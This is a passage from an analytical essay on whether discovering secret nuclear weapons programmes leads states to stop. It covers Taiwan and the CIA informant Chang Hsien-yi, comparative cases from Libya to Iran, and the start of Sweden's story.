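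By January 1977 the State Department had learned that INER was still in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing. It is hard to tell whether Chiang had lied in September or his scientists had carried on without him. Either way, the Americans could not rely on a premier's word to know what INER was doing. Burr reports that American officials suspected some scientists and technicians of wanting to work on weapons whatever their leaders promised, which was one reason the officials thought they had to keep watching.

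A team of American experts inspected the sites that month. When they explained which kinds of research the United States would no longer accept, INER's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes", the embassy reported. Unger thought the team's findings confirmed his suspicion that INER was carrying out a decision to acquire the means of making a nuclear explosive. Then someone, most likely an IAEA inspector, told an American official in Tokyo about an opening in the pond that held the reactor's used fuel. Safeguards did not cover the opening, so the staff could have removed fuel rods through it for reprocessing. Inspectors had found no sign that this had happened.

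In March President Jimmy Carter's new administration demanded that Taiwan redirect all its nuclear research. It instructed Unger to tell Chiang that much of INER's work had "far greater relevance" to explosives than to power. Taiwan was to stop any work leading to weapons-usable material, which ruled out enrichment and heavy water as well as reprocessing. It was also to shut down the research reactor, send all its plutonium to the United States, and avoid anything that the Americans, after consultation, judged useful for a nuclear explosive.

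Chiang accepted in April. Taiwan closed the reprocessing laboratory, ended the Dutch deal and stopped the reactor. All but a few INER officials believed the reactor was down for routine maintenance. Unger thought the leadership was making an honest if reluctant effort. He had heard of discontent among the nuclear scientists, so he urged Washington to help the moderates. The Americans let the reactor restart in 1978, so Taiwan kept its source of plutonium, but the conditions included an eventual change to a fuel less useful for weapons.

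The 1978 confrontation rested on weaker evidence. An American team that visited in the summer picked up signs that the Chungshan institute might be secretly enriching uranium, and could not rule out similar work elsewhere. The institute's director had not wanted the team there. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, wrote to Chiang, by now president, about the institute and about research on separating uranium with lasers. Unger had never seen Chiang so annoyed. Chiang complained that the Americans were treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but within a week he replied that Taiwan had no intention whatsoever of developing nuclear weapons and was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water. At about that time, State Department intelligence officials concluded in a briefing that there was no evidence of a weapons programme, though some of INER's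 projects needed close scrutiny. Taiwan may have been keeping its word, or it may have hidden the work well.

### The hidden plant

On 1 January 1979 the United States recognised the government in Beijing, and a year later its defence treaty with Taiwan ended. At a symposium in Taiwan that winter a senior official argued for developing nuclear weapons, against strong opposition. "We need not keep the promise strictly and suffer," he said, according to the American embassy. But when inspectors came in May 1979, INER's staff were highly cooperative, and the inspectors apparently found nothing that worried them.

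Small-scale work may still have continued. In 2004 the Associated Press reported that IAEA samples suggested plutonium separation experiments had gone on until about 1984. Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council replied in the Taipei Times (2004) that the experiments had nothing to do with weapons and had ended in the late 1970s. The Associated Press relied on unnamed diplomats and preliminary results, so the later date is uncertain. If it is right, Taiwan broke its 1977 and 1978 promises for years without the inspectors noticing.

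The larger breach came later in the 1980s. David Albright and Andrea Stricker wrote the fullest history of the programme, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. They found that in 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the head of the armed forces, ordered INER to be able to produce nuclear weapons within three to six months of a decision. That was as long as the military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack. Taiwan had ruled out a full test early on, so its scientists relied on computer simulations and experiments with high explosives. They planned a weapon small enough to fit into a modified fuel tank on a fighter aircraft. They also started building a fairly large secret plant to separate plutonium from the research reactor's fuel.

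The 1977 agreement had forced a temporary halt to the weapons design work, but Albright and Stricker judge that it failed on technical grounds because its wording left Taiwan room for interpretation. Its other effects lasted longer. The United States had begun removing used reactor fuel from Taiwan, and Taiwan had to hide its new plant instead of buying one openly in Europe.

### Chang Hsien-yi

Chang was an army officer trained in nuclear science at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. After earning a doctorate in the United States, he returned to Taiwan in 1977 and led the development of computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions at INER, where he became deputy director. In a 2025 interview with CNN, reported in Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, he recalled that a man claiming to work for a nuclear power company had invited him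 to lunch in 1969 or 1970. Chang declined, and learned only years later that the caller was from the CIA.

Accounts of when the CIA recruited him differ. He told CNN that he agreed to talk in 1980, passed a lie-detector test, did occasional tasks and became an informant in 1984. BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis* puts his recruitment in the early 1980s. The publisher's description of Albright and Stricker's book at Barnes & Noble says he informed for six years, which would mean he started in about 1982. The dates may refer to different steps in his recruitment. Albright and Stricker found that he was not yet spying in the 1970s, contrary to what many people had assumed. The United States therefore probably had at least one other source in that decade.

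For four years Chang met a CIA officer he knew as Mark every few months in safe houses around Taipei. Chang confirmed intelligence from other sources, reported on recent projects and photographed documents. On 8 January 1988 his wife and children left for a holiday in Japan, and the next day he flew to the United States on a false passport that the CIA had provided.

Chiang Ching-kuo died on 13 January. Four days later David Dean, the American representative in Taipei, took a State Department memorandum to Lee Teng-hui, the vice president who had succeeded Chiang. A large team of American inspectors arrived on 19 January and first had INER shut down the research reactor. The IAEA, which knew nothing of the confrontation, cabled to ask whether there had been a nuclear accident.

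The Americans also found the new separation facility. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there, according to Burr, but building the facility had broken the earlier agreements. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported that Taiwan had stopped construction by March. Fifty trucks then filled the plant with concrete, using most of the island's daily concrete production. Lee gave President Ronald Reagan a written guarantee, and American specialists oversaw the removal of the reactor's heavy water and used fuel. Farley writes that by late 1988 the United States no longer had significant concerns.

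Albright thinks Chang was the most important informant in the closure. Taiwan had always had a civilian explanation for its research, and American officials had not known how to overcome it. Albright told CNN that Chang gave the United States "heavy evidence that Taiwan couldn't deny". Chang told the BBC that he took no documents with him, because the Americans already had the evidence and needed a person to corroborate it. His corroboration would help explain why the 1988 stop went further than the earlier ones. Taiwan had still been able to deny that it wanted weapons when the evidence was suspicious purchases and an unguarded opening in a fuel pond.

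Tung Chao-chin (童, 2026), in *台灣核彈* ("Taiwan's Nuclear Bomb"), doubts that Chang was a long-serving spy. Tung argues that the new facility stood in plain sight, so if Chang had been reporting on it, the Americans could have sent inspectors and kept their agent in place. Tung suspects that the Americans brought Chang out to embarrass the dying Chiang into dismissing General Hau, and learned of the facility only when they questioned Chang afterwards. The evidence is that INER staff remembered the American inspectors looking surprised when they saw it.

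This evidence is weak, since the CIA may not have told the inspectors everything it knew. Concern for Chang's safety could also explain the timing. Farley writes that American officials feared his information was so specific that Taiwan's security services could trace it to him, although Tung found no sign that the services suspected him. Even on Tung's account, the plant closed because the Americans learned of it. The disagreement is over whether they knew before January 1988.

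### Other reasons to stop

At the workshop that Hersman and Peters organised in 2006, thirteen former officials and scholars rated the causes of each nuclear reversal. They put foreign pressure first for Taiwan and the American security guarantee second, while for South Korea they put the guarantee first.

The history supports that order. A growing American commitment might explain why South Korea stopped, but the American commitment to Taiwan kept weakening. The United States had about 8,000 troops on the island before the withdrawals of the 1970s and none after 1979. It removed its nuclear weapons in 1974, and in 1982 it promised Beijing that it would reduce arms sales to Taiwan. Taiwan had more reason to want a bomb in 1988 than in 1972. Albright and Stricker stress that Taiwan gave up the programme without settling its conflict with China or fully trusting the United States.

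Discovery was effective because Taiwan still depended on the Americans for arms, reactor fuel and whatever protection remained. Burr (2007), in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*, doubts that approaches to Taiwan's leader, Chiang, would have worked nearly so well without this dependence. Burr adds that secrecy helped, because Chiang could give way without worrying about public opinion. But dependence alone had not kept Taiwan from weapons work at any time since the 1960s. Taiwan stopped only when the Americans knew of particular work and threatened to act.

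Beijing's threat is a cause that depended less on American detection. Deng Xiaoping, who came to power in 1978, warned that China would respond with force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons, and Chang took him seriously. The threat is a good reason not to test or announce a bomb, but it explains less well why Taiwan closed a hidden plant in 1988, since General Hau had ordered the new capability years after Deng's warning. Beijing, like Washington, also had to know about nuclear work before it could punish Taiwan for it.

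Chiang's death removed a leader who had made and broken such promises before. Lee was a reformer with little hold over the army and may have been glad to be rid of Hau's project. Reagan's officials saw the succession as an opportunity but, according to Albright and Stricker, also feared that Hau would seize power and order the weapons built. But Lee had been president for only four days when Dean called on him. There is no sign that he had planned to close the programme, or that he could have done so against the army's wishes without an American demand to cite. And Chiang had yielded each time the Americans confronted him.

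Lee or his successors might have stopped the programme eventually. Taiwan ended martial law in 1987 and became a democracy in the 1990s, and a free press would have made the programme hard to keep secret. But that would probably have been too late to stop Taiwan from gaining the capability, if American intelligence was right that Taiwan was one or two years away from it in 1988.

The best argument for the demand-side explanation is that Taiwan wanted only the ability to build a bomb on demand. If it never meant to build one in peacetime, then detection did not prevent an arsenal, because the government had already decided against one. It made that decision partly because it feared American and Chinese reactions, so outside influence still played a part. Detection took away the ability to build weapons within months. With a working plant, Taiwan's restraint would have depended on whoever was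 in charge during a crisis with China, possibly Hau.

Taiwan would almost certainly not have stopped in 1988 if nobody had known about its weapons program. It was building the plant when the United States intervened, the design work was well advanced, and its reasons for wanting a bomb had grown. The evidence that detection mattered is stronger for Taiwan than for South Korea, where the warhead team was doing badly and Park felt safer by the time he suspended the work.

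### What the broken promises imply

Taiwan broke the assurances it gave in 1973, in 1976, and in 1977 and 1978. It kept the first for less than three years and the second for about four months. The assurances of 1977 and 1978 held longer, perhaps until the mid-1980s, or hardly at all if the Associated Press was right about the plutonium experiments. Only these later assurances came with a stopped reactor, a closed laboratory and regular American visits, which suggests that those measures did more to restrain Taiwan than the promises did.

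American officials warned, in a document that Thinking Taiwan quotes, that the problem might recur when American "supervision and pressure" relaxed, because Taiwan's fears would remain while American protection became less credible. Hersman and Peters compare the programme to a rheostat, a dial that Taiwan turned up or down as its circumstances changed.

Yet supervision never really lapsed. Taiwan resumed work in 1976 despite a warning that the Americans would keep watching, and built its separation plant while American and IAEA inspectors were still visiting its reactors. Monitoring therefore did not deter every restart, but it did catch the larger ones before Taiwan had a stock of separated plutonium. (Hersman and Peters write that Taiwan had separated 30 kilograms by 1978, but this is hard to believe because a Taiwanese official expected the laboratory doing the work to produce about 300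 grams a year.) There is no unmonitored period for comparison, but a government that cheated while inspectors were visiting would very probably have gone further without them.

The settlement of 1988 relied less on monitoring. With the reactor closed and its fuel removed, Taiwan could not restart the programme by reopening a laboratory, and Albright and Stricker estimate that rebuilding would take several years. Hunter, in *The Changing Global Politics of Nuclear Weapons*, sees no sign that Taiwan wants to rebuild. According to the BBC, some Taiwanese presidents have hinted at reviving the programme, but American objections quickly ended the talk. Taiwan lost its reactor, became a democracy and remained under observation in the same years, so nobody can say how much of its later restraint is due to monitoring.

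### Patriot or traitor

People in Taiwan mostly argue about whether Chang had the right to decide. Alexander Huang, a professor of strategic studies at Tamkang University, told CNN that Chang was a traitor because nuclear weapons would have helped Taiwan bargain with Beijing. Wang Ting-yu, a lawmaker in the Democratic Progressive Party, which opposes nuclear weapons, told the BBC that betraying one's country "cannot be forgiven" whatever one's politics. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2019) instead blames the United States for stripping Taiwan of strategic capabilities while allowing China to build up its own.

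Chang denies that he betrayed anyone. He has said he feared "politically ambitious people" would use the weapons (Taipei Times, 2017), and he told the BBC that a group of generals loyal to Chiang Kai-shek's widow had set up a separate chain of command to speed up the work. He also says the Chernobyl accident of 1986 strengthened his conviction. Albright and Stricker call him a patriot and want Taiwan's government to recognise his heroism. Albright thinks that if the programme had succeeded, a Chinese attack would have been more likely and Taiwan might have lost American military aid. Su Tzu-yun, of a defence research institute in Taiwan, thinks the loss has mattered little, because precision missiles can now destroy a Chinese landing force, as the government once intended tactical nuclear weapons to do. The warrant for Chang's arrest expired in 2000, but he has never returned to Taiwan.

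## What happened elsewhere when secret nuclear work was discovered?

South Korea and Taiwan both relied on the United States for protection, so the country that discovered their weapons work could also punish them for it. Looking at states that depended less on whoever found them out helps separate the effect of discovery from the effect of dependence. Libya gave up its programme, and Israel bombed Syria's. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea went on to build the bomb. Iran has at different times halted work, bargained over it, resumed it and gone to war with the states trying to end it.

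### Hiders and sheltered states

In *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Vipin Narang (2016) describes four ways states pursue the bomb. Hedgers develop the technology but put off deciding whether to build a weapon. Sprinters build one as fast as they can, which only major powers can do without fear of being stopped. Sheltered pursuers have a great power that tolerates their programme because it needs them for something else. Hiders lack both that strength and a protector, so they work in secret. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw, 2022), a review of Narang's later book, quotes him as writing that hiders expect "a violent fate if discovered".

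Narang counts ten states that tried to build the bomb in secret, of which only South Africa succeeded, according to a review from NDU Press (2024). "Most get caught along the way," he says in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, giving Libya, Iraq and Syria as examples.

Nine of ten attempts at hiding failed, but this is weaker evidence for the power of detection than it seems, because a hider can fail for other reasons. Iraq, for example, lost its programme after it invaded Kuwait and provoked a war. The count also depends on which states Narang calls hiders. Israel and Pakistan concealed their weapons work too, and outsiders discovered it, but he classes both as sheltered because the United States let them continue. If states count as sheltered because they survived discovery, the hiders' record will understate how often secret programmes succeeded. Narang can partly answer this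 objection, since his theory depends on whether a great power had some other use for the state. That is easy to establish for Pakistan after 1979, but harder for Israel in the early 1960s.

### Libya

Muammar Gaddafi pursued nuclear weapons for about three decades, and most of the effort was wasted. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) uses archives and fieldwork to describe the programme from the inside. Libyan scientists spent the 1980s trying and failing to make centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s, and the regime had so few scientists that it could not dismiss those who did not turn up for work. Staff left some equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would break it. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of the Soviet research reactor.

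Libya could not make what it needed for a nuclear weapon, so from 1997 it tried to buy it from a smuggling network led by Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's enrichment programme. The network sold Libya centrifuges, uranium gas to feed them and drawings of a warhead. Libya also ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. The CIA and the British intelligence service MI6 learned of the purchases because they had penetrated the network.

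In March 2003, days before American and British forces invaded Iraq, Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, approached MI6 with an offer to discuss his country's unconventional weapons. The three governments then negotiated in secret, but for months Libya did not let foreign experts in. At the beginning of October, the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto at the request of Western governments, which had the containers removed. About two weeks later, American and British experts were in Libya, and another visit followed in December. On 19 December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American aircraft began flying out centrifuge parts and documents the next month.

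American officials involved in the talks gave much of the credit to the seizure, because it showed Libya that they knew about its dealings with Khan. The order of events supports this view, since Libya had stalled over visits for months and then allowed one within weeks of the seizure. It had also let the shipment go ahead during the talks, which suggests that Gaddafi hoped to keep the enrichment programme or at least get more in return for giving it up. But Libya had started the talks seven months before the seizure, so the seizure does not explain why it wanted a deal.

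Sanctions better explain why Libya was willing to negotiate over its weapons. In 1992 the United Nations restricted flights and arms sales to Libya over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, in Scotland, and American sanctions kept out oil companies that Libya wanted back. Martin Indyk, a Middle East official under President Bill Clinton, wrote in 2004 that Libyan envoys had offered to give up their unconventional weapons in secret talks in 1999. Clinton's officials put Lockerbie first, partly because they thought Libya barely had a nuclear programme. After Libya accepted responsibility for the bombing in August 2003, its weapons were the main obstacle to lifting American sanctions. Yet Libya had bought much of its centrifuge equipment after 1999, so wanting better relations was not enough to make it end the programme.

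Vice President Dick Cheney and other members of George W. Bush's administration credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to disarm. Kusa made his approach when the invasion was imminent, and Gaddafi had reason to fear that he might be next. If fear was the cause, detection may have mattered less. The United States invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, so Gaddafi could fear an invasion without believing that it had found his. But Libya made its 1999 offer well before any threat of invasion. By December 2003 the American army was also fighting an insurgency in Iraq, which made a second invasion less likely than it had seemed in March.

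Libya also lost little by giving up a failing programme. Khan's equipment might eventually have rescued it, but in 2003 Libya still lacked important centrifuge parts and had not enriched any uranium. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Libya never got close to a weapon.

The explanations are compatible. Sanctions, and perhaps fear, gave Gaddafi a reason to negotiate, and the state of the programme meant he had little to lose. The seizure made it hard for him to keep part of the programme. If nobody had known about the Khan purchases, Libya would probably still have sought a deal in 2003, but it could have surrendered its chemical weapons and kept the centrifuges. Detection very likely made Libya's disarmament more complete, but Libya probably would not have built a bomb in that decade even without it.

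Other governments have since had reason to avoid such a bargain. In 2011 NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. Braut-Hegghammer thinks states would have been much more reluctant to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya. North Korea's government said much the same at the time.

### Syria

Israel ended Syria's programme by force in September 2007, when its aircraft destroyed a reactor of North Korean design in the eastern desert. Israeli intelligence had obtained photographs of the reactor's interior a few months earlier. Narang told MIT that President Bashar al-Assad had come "within weeks of the finish line". He must have meant starting the reactor, since Syria would still have had to produce plutonium, separate it and build a weapon.

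Detection was decisive in Syria, but Syria is not a case of nuclear restraint, because Assad neither held back nor gave anything up. Israel could act without his cooperation because it knew about one vital building and was willing to risk a war by bombing it.

### Israel

Israel built a secret reactor, with French help, at Dimona in the Negev desert. American spy planes photographed the construction site in 1958, but analysts did not recognise it as a reactor for making plutonium until late 1960. Israel had its first weapon more than six years later.

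In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion, and then his successor, Levi Eshkol, that Israel would put American support at serious risk if it did not allow regular visits to Dimona. Eshkol agreed, and American scientists went about once a year from 1964 to 1969. But the visits were short, the Israelis controlled what the scientists saw, and no team found the underground plant that separated plutonium. Israel assembled its first nuclear devices just before the war of June 1967.

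Kennedy had less to withhold than later presidents. France supplied the reactor and most of Israel's combat aircraft, while the United States sold Israel few major weapons until the mid-1960s. By 1968 Israel wanted American Phantom jets. Paul Warnke, a senior defence official, tried to make the sale depend on nuclear restraint, but President Lyndon Johnson overruled him. In 1969 President Richard Nixon's advisers considered withholding the jets, but Nixon decided against it. That September he and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding. As historians reconstruct it, Israel would not test or announce a weapon, and the United States would stop pressing it to join the NPT.

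According to MIT, Israel was able to finish its weapons in the 1960s partly because of tacit American support. Tacit support describes Johnson and Nixon better than Kennedy, who made a serious threat but lacked proof of what Israel was doing underground. In Taiwan in 1988 the Americans had a witness from inside the programme, while at Dimona they had guided tours. By the time the United States had more leverage over Israel, it was too late to prevent a weapon.

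### Pakistan

Pakistan decided to build a bomb in January 1972, weeks after it lost a war with India and the territory that became Bangladesh. In 1976 it signed a contract for a French reprocessing plant, shortly after South Korea had given one up. American pressure helped to end this sale too, in 1978. But Pakistan had another way to get fissile material. Khan had returned from the Netherlands with stolen centrifuge designs at the end of 1975, and his team was building an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. By April 1979 the Americans knew enough about the plant to cut off most of their aid, as US law required, but Pakistan kept building.

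In December 1979 Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the resistance. According to Shaw's summary of Narang's account, the United States then prioritised confronting the Soviet Union over preventing a Pakistani bomb. In 1981 Congress allowed aid to Pakistan to resume despite the enrichment work, and President Ronald Reagan's administration offered $3.2 billion over six years.

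Washington knew what it was tolerating in Pakistan. In 1982 Reagan sent an envoy, Vernon Walters, to confront Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, with intelligence about the nuclear programme, and Zia denied it. A 1985 law made aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, kept certifying this until 1989, the year Soviet forces left Afghanistan. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify it, and the aid stopped. Pakistan could already assemble a weapon by then, and it carried out its first tests in May 1998, two weeks after India tested.

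Pressure alone probably would not have stopped Pakistan, even if the United States had kept it up. Pakistan continued its nuclear work through the aid cut of 1979 and the longer one after 1990. It had no American guarantee against India to lose, and China gave it technical help. The United States therefore had less leverage over Pakistan than over South Korea, even before the war in Afghanistan gave Washington a reason not to use that leverage.

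### North Korea

In 1982 an American satellite photographed what looked like a reactor under construction at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. Images from 1984 showed a cooling tower, and by the end of the decade American analysts had identified a large building that looked like a reprocessing plant. But the United States had almost nothing to withhold from North Korea, because it gave the country no aid and hardly traded with it.

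The Soviet Union had leverage over North Korea, which was short of energy and wanted Soviet power reactors. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, recount how Moscow, under American pressure, agreed to supply four reactors only if North Korea joined the NPT. North Korea joined in 1985 but did not sign a safeguards agreement until 1992, long after the treaty's eighteen-month limit for negotiating one. It signed only after a Russian minister threatened to stop arms sales and supplies of oil and nuclear fuel. Soviet and Russian leverage got inspectors into the country but did not end the nuclear programme.

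IAEA inspectors visited North Korea six times between May 1992 and February 1993. North Korea had declared that it separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. The inspectors took samples from the sealed boxes where technicians had handled the material. One form of plutonium decays into another element, americium, at a known rate, so the proportion of americium shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium three times between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated that it might have 7 to 14 kilograms, perhaps enough for one or two bombs.

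American satellites had meanwhile spotted camouflaged waste sites, where samples could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. The IAEA asked to visit two sites, and North Korea refused. The agency then demanded a special inspection, using that power for the first time since recently reaffirming it. North Korea refused again and announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the NPT. In April the IAEA's board referred the case to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, after the United States agreed to further talks.

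The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon but decided that a war would be too destructive. The Security Council could not agree on how to respond, partly because China could veto any action. The United States therefore negotiated the Agreed Framework of October 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for energy aid, relief from sanctions and security assurances. The freeze lasted until 2002 and covered both the existing reactor and a larger one under construction, which could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

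The deal also largely confined inspectors to the frozen facilities, while North Korea worked secretly on enriching uranium elsewhere. The United States confronted it about this work in October 2002, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, declared its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a weapon in October 2006.

Peh and Park argue that detection worked in North Korea, although prevention did not. In their view, the function of the NPT and the IAEA is to produce evidence that other governments will accept. Neither can punish a state, so they think it is a mistake to judge the two only by whether the state gets a bomb. When the Security Council demanded in 1993 that North Korea comply, it relied on the IAEA's finding, not on American intelligence. Peh and Park add that this evidence helped make the 1994 deal possible, and that the deal delayed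 the weapons programme.

This defence of the IAEA is reasonable, but it gives the agency somewhat too much credit. American satellites found the reactor and the waste sites. The inspectors missed the enrichment work, which Peh and Park blame on the limits in the 1994 deal. They also list Syria among the cases the IAEA detected on its own, but inspectors took samples there in 2008, after Israel had bombed the reactor.

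Their argument counts against relying on detection alone to produce restraint. If a state can still build a bomb after detection has worked as intended, something else has to make it stop. In North Korea's case, the evidence helped bring about a delay because the United States had something to offer. China had more leverage over North Korea than anyone else after the Soviet collapse, but Narang thinks it sheltered the programme, and that North Korea could not have built the bomb without that shelter.

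### Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water facility at Arak. The IAEA had not found either site, but its inspectors later confirmed both.

In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its work on weapon design in the autumn of 2003, mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of its hidden nuclear work. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterwards. The invasion of neighbouring Iraq in March 2003 may have contributed to the halt. Even so, this is one of the better documented cases in which exposure led a government to stop secret weapons work, and Iran did not depend on the United States.

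Iran did not give up enrichment, which it defended as its right under the NPT. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005, and the Security Council imposed the first sanctions in December 2006. Because the facts were already known, Peh and Park attribute the delay to Iranian obstruction and international politics. Later American and European sanctions sharply reduced Iran's oil exports. In 2015 Iran accepted the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which limited its enrichment and gave inspectors wide access in return for sanctions relief. Narang told MIT that very few instruments besides this agreement had moved a state from hiding back to hedging.

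President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to it. Iran started exceeding the limits the following year, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. American sanctions were harsh after 2018, but they gave the United States less leverage because Iran now had less reason to believe that complying would end them.

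On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States joined the 12-day campaign. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

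The strikes also left the IAEA unable to establish how much highly enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate as 440.9 kilograms, for the day the bombing started. Iran may have enough for as many as ten weapons if it enriches the material further, according to NPR's *IAEA chief says inspectors will visit nuclear sites under Iran-U.S. interim deal* (2026).

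Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that this war also damaged nuclear facilities. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) dates the ceasefire to 8 April and a memorandum on ending the war to 18 June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. In June, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspections of the enrichment sites were "going to happen".

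They had not happened when the agency's board met in November. Murphy reports that in the previous quarter inspectors had visited only the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Grossi had said in March that the agency believed much of the most highly enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, but inspectors have been unable to check.

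Negotiators missed the 17 August deadline for a final agreement. In November Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said that no enriched material would leave the country, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Will Not Allow Enriched Nuclear Material to Leave the Country* (2026). In remarks published on 6 December, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran was willing to talk if the United States was sincere. He wanted it to either meet seven Iranian demands or take confidence-building steps, according to Xinhua. He also wants an interim agreement to end the war in Lebanon, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's demands*.

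Iran has no known nuclear weapon, but 24 years after its secret nuclear work was exposed, it has not agreed to give up the means of making one. The bombing set back its ability to enrich uranium but also left outsiders knowing much less about its program. Inspectors could measure the stockpile while Iran let them in, but since June 2025 they have had to rely on inference.

### Discovery and leverage

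Discovering secret nuclear work does not stop a determined government if the country that discovers it has no leverage. The United States identified Dimona more than six years before Israel had a weapon, and it photographed Yongbyon 24 years before North Korea's first test. In South Korea, the French plant was canceled within 18 months of the first vague warning, although the United States had weaker evidence than it later had about North Korea. More warning would not have helped much in Pakistan or North Korea, because the United States already knew enough to act.

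Motive could explain some of this difference. States with dangerous enemies and no protector want the bomb more, and they also have less protection to lose. But Taiwan was in much the same position by 1988 and still stopped. It differed from Pakistan in its dependence on the United States, which needed little from it in return.

The table leaves out Syria, where Israel used force instead of persuading the government to stop. Iran appears twice because its incentives changed. One cell has no clear case, perhaps because a great power can more easily watch a state that depends on it, as with South Korea.

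| | Outsiders had leverage and used it effectively | Outsiders lacked leverage, held it back or lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered before it had a weapon | South Korea and Taiwan stopped; Libya disarmed, though its programme was failing; Iran accepted limits in 2015 | Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons; Iran expanded enrichment after 2018 |
| Largely hidden | No clear case | South Africa built weapons; Iraq continued until the 1991 war |

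## Which states stopped without being found out?

South Africa hid most of its nuclear weapons work and then scrapped the weapons anyway. Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina and Brazil also gave up weapons work, or work that could have led to weapons, without an outside power uncovering a secret programme and forcing the government to end it. These five are the best evidence for the demand-side explanation. But outsiders could see some of the work in every case, so the strength of that evidence depends on what foreign governments knew, or would soon have learned, and whether that influenced each decision.

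### Sweden's plans for 100 bombs

Sweden was neutral, had no ally to protect it and lay within easy reach of the Soviet Union. Within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, its military leaders asked the new defence research institute, FOA, for a report on atomic weapons. Jonter (2019), in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, describes how FOA and a government-controlled company, AB Atomenergi, divided the work in 1949. The company would build reactors and a reprocessing plant for a civilian power programme, designed so that it could also supply plutonium for bombs, and FOA would do the weapons research.

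According to *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001), which draws on FOA's declassified files, the institute concluded in 1955 that it could make a weapon if it had the plutonium, and that the first would take up to six years. The plan was for 100 small bombs, mainly for use against an invasion. In 1962 a study group working for the Supreme Commander, the head of the armed forces, estimated that the bombs would take about 5 per cent of the defence budget between 1965 and 1975, and thought Sweden could afford this without serious cuts to other weapons.

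Sweden was still some way from a bomb when it stopped. FOA used only about 0.7 kilograms of plutonium in all its research, while its planners expected to need 9 or 10 kilograms for each weapon. Sweden had no reprocessing plant, although AB Atomenergi had bought land for one on the west coast, and it lacked enough heavy water free of foreign inspection. Jonter (2010) judges in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* that by 1968 the country could have produced weapons within a few years. In 1965 the military estimated that it would take five and a half years to get from a decision to production.

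### How Sweden turned against the bomb

Few people outside a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed a Swedish bomb until 1954, when the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for one. The Conservatives soon supported him. The governing Social Democrats were split, and their prime minister, Tage Erlander, at first favoured the bomb. When the party's board debated the question in February 1956, Inga Thorsson, who led the party's women's federation, said the federation would publicly oppose the bomb. She and Ulla Lindström, a cabinet minister, left the meeting in protest. Erlander persuaded the board to postpone a decision, partly by arguing that Sweden did not yet know enough about making nuclear weapons.

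In 1958 the government asked parliament to choose between two research programmes, one to prepare for making a bomb and the other to study how to protect the country from a nuclear attack. Parliament approved the second and left open whether to build a bomb, a policy that politicians called freedom of action.

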